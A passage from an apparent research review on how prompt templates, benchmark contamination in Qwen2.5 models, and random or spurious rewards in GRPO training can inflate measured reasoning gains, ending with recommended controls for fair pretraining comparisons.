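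Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After the extra practice, that lead was almost gone. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead, which suggests that training on a stronger model's long traces had improved it in a way that brief practice didn't.

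This is a useful replication with a different method, but the practice may do more than teach the format. Several of the fine-tuned versions owed their scores to reinforcement learning, so the base model received some of the same training. The models might also have recovered memorised answers, because Qwen2.5 had probably seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining. Wang and Heckel trained on half the questions, tested on the other half, and got nearly equal results. That rules out much overfitting during practice, but not memorisation in pretraining, which would affect both halves.

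### Qwen2.5 without a template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 questions from MATH's training set. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question came in a suitable template. Even without a template, Qwen2.5 models answered every question.

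Their accuracy was also highest without one. These are scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Prompt | MATH-500 (%) | Average of five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's conversation template | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| The question alone | 69.0 | 38.2 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions and answers joined into plain text. A bare question would then resemble the pretraining data more closely than a question in a template. Alibaba did use question-answer pairs in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining, but Liu, Chen and colleagues inferred their layout from the scores. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data.

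The choice of prompt can therefore create an apparent training gain. A researcher who starts with Qwen's template at 50.6% and reaches 69% through reinforcement learning could report an 18-point improvement, although the original model already scored 69% without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web article, reports a 19.4% gain on MATH-500 from a prompt unrelated to the task.

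### Test problems in the pretraining data

To look for memorised problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The table gives the share of problems for which a model reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
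| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. One problem was cut even shorter, to "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ be a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the right answer, 7, although the condition can't be deduced from the opening words.

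This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included many of the problems. It doesn't show how many points memorization adds to the score, because a model may be able to solve a problem without memorization even if the problem was in its training data. The test can also miss leaks, because a model trained on a reworded copy of a problem may have memorized the answer but be unable to reproduce the original text.

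### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Memorised problems became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly uninformative ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
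| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models usually gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

Clipping, a feature of GRPO, can stop random rewards from cancelling out on average. It removes the effect of further reward once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, typically 20%, and of further penalty once the probability has fallen by that fraction. With random rewards, the remaining updates push the probability back towards its starting value. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach a limit on either side, at 0.4 or 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be an impossible 1.02, so only the lower limit applies and the net push is upwards. Training therefore strengthens whatever the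 model already tends to write.

Shao and colleagues think this was mainly a habit of writing Python code, for Qwen2.5-Math. 65% of the model's answers contained code, although it couldn't run any. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code. Making the model open with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

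Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, which Qwen2.5 can't have seen. Many answers are long decimals, so they gave partial credit for an answer $a$ when the correct one is $b$:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 168, an answer of 168.5 scores 0.75 and an answer of 148 scores 0.44.

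With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and the gains faded on ten-step problems. Inverting the reward made performance collapse.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which memorised answers can't explain. But code can't be the whole explanation either, because rewarding wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python.

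The arithmetic experiment also changed the kind of problem and the reward, not just whether the model had seen the problems, and writing code may help less on arithmetic. The two AIME years are a closer comparison. Random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which no model had seen, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This favours memorisation as the explanation, but each year has only 30 problems, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

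### Evidence from 2026

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training on wrong rewards went on, the MATH-500 answers became easier for the model to predict, but the full text of the problems and answers became harder. This split did not appear on LiveMathBench or in Llama. Copying activations from the trained model into the original restored many of the newly correct answers, and the pattern suggested that retrieval begins in layers 18 to 20. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B did not.

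These results make retrieval more plausible, but Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That group could also include questions that the model solved by adopting a better method.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can help without leaked problems. They generated new word problems in the style of GSM8K and trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on them:

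| Checkpoint | Starting score (%) | Average gain with correct rewards (points) | Average gain with random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining, 34 billion tokens | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3.9 trillion tokens | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | – | 26.8 |

The large gain from random rewards appeared soon after the data changed to a more task-focused mix, but it was erratic. Four of the eight runs reached 59% or more, and the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points across twelve mid-training checkpoints.

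In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every training problem with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. Under random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no score went above 23%. The training contained no problems to learn from, so the model must have become better at using skills it already had.

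The role of clipping is also still disputed. The 2026 conference abstract of *Spurious Rewards* keeps it as the main explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects it and argues that random rewards do less damage to models that are already accurate, because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. But when Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same answers and random rewards, the one from mid-training still gained more.

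Memorisation and better use of existing skills could both have contributed to Qwen's gains. Either way, a base score can greatly understate what a model will reach after training. Two OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5% on the new problems, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

### What equal fine-tuning leaves behind

If one base model leads another because it knows the format, giving both the same fine-tuning should remove most of that lead, as probably happened with RLP. A gap that remains is better evidence of ability, but it can have other causes.

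Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether fine-tuning removes the effect of leaked problems. They continued pretraining four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they inserted five copies of the GSM8K test set and of MBPP, a programming benchmark, among the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no advantage. After both versions went through the same clean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the advantage returned, exceeding 2 points in nearly every case and reaching about 4 for the smallest model.

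Fine-tuning raised the contaminated models' advantage only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also raised it, by less, on related but unleaked tests, so the models may have learned something general from the extra problems. More copies of a test might have stronger effects. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on MATH's training set improves results on its test set when pretraining included fewer than ten copies of the test, but can worsen them after heavier contamination.

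An advantage that appears only after fine-tuning could therefore come from leaked test problems. Nothing in Akter and colleagues' results suggests that leaks caused the delayed benefit of their long traces, but fine-tuning the models equally isn't enough to rule leaks out. Their combined model's 21-point lead over the baseline is much larger than any gain from five hidden copies.

Giving models the same fine-tuning doesn't remove differences in how much reasoning data they were trained on, such as the difference between Akter and colleagues' models. Their baseline also scored below chance on science, which suggests that the same fine-tuning doesn't always make models equally ready to answer.

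A real difference in reasoning can also be mistaken for a difference in format, because fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens of worked solutions can teach the weaker model enough to close the gap. Testing after several amounts of fine-tuning would help distinguish the two, since a gap in format should close faster than a gap in skill.

### Controls for a sound comparison

To measure how much reasoning data in pretraining improves reasoning, researchers would need to:

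- Match total training compute. If the question is about timing, also give both models the same reasoning examples and the same number of passes over them, at different stages.
- Include a control model that trains on questions and answers in the same format but without useful reasoning, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their mathematical web pages.
- Test each base model with several prompts, including the question alone, and report how many answers were unfinished or unreadable.
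- Fine-tune all models on the same data, with the learning rate tuned for each model, and repeat with at least one other dataset.
- Search the data from every stage for test problems, including paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, combines searches for exact passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.
- Check models for memorised problems before reinforcement learning as well as after it, because *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning makes contamination harder to detect.
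- Use problems created after the training data was complete, along with versions of older problems that have new numbers and wording.
- Run reinforcement learning with random rewards as a control, which *Spurious Rewards* also recommends, and subtract any gain it produces before crediting the correct rewards.
- Repeat both pretraining and post-training with different random seeds, and test more than one model family.
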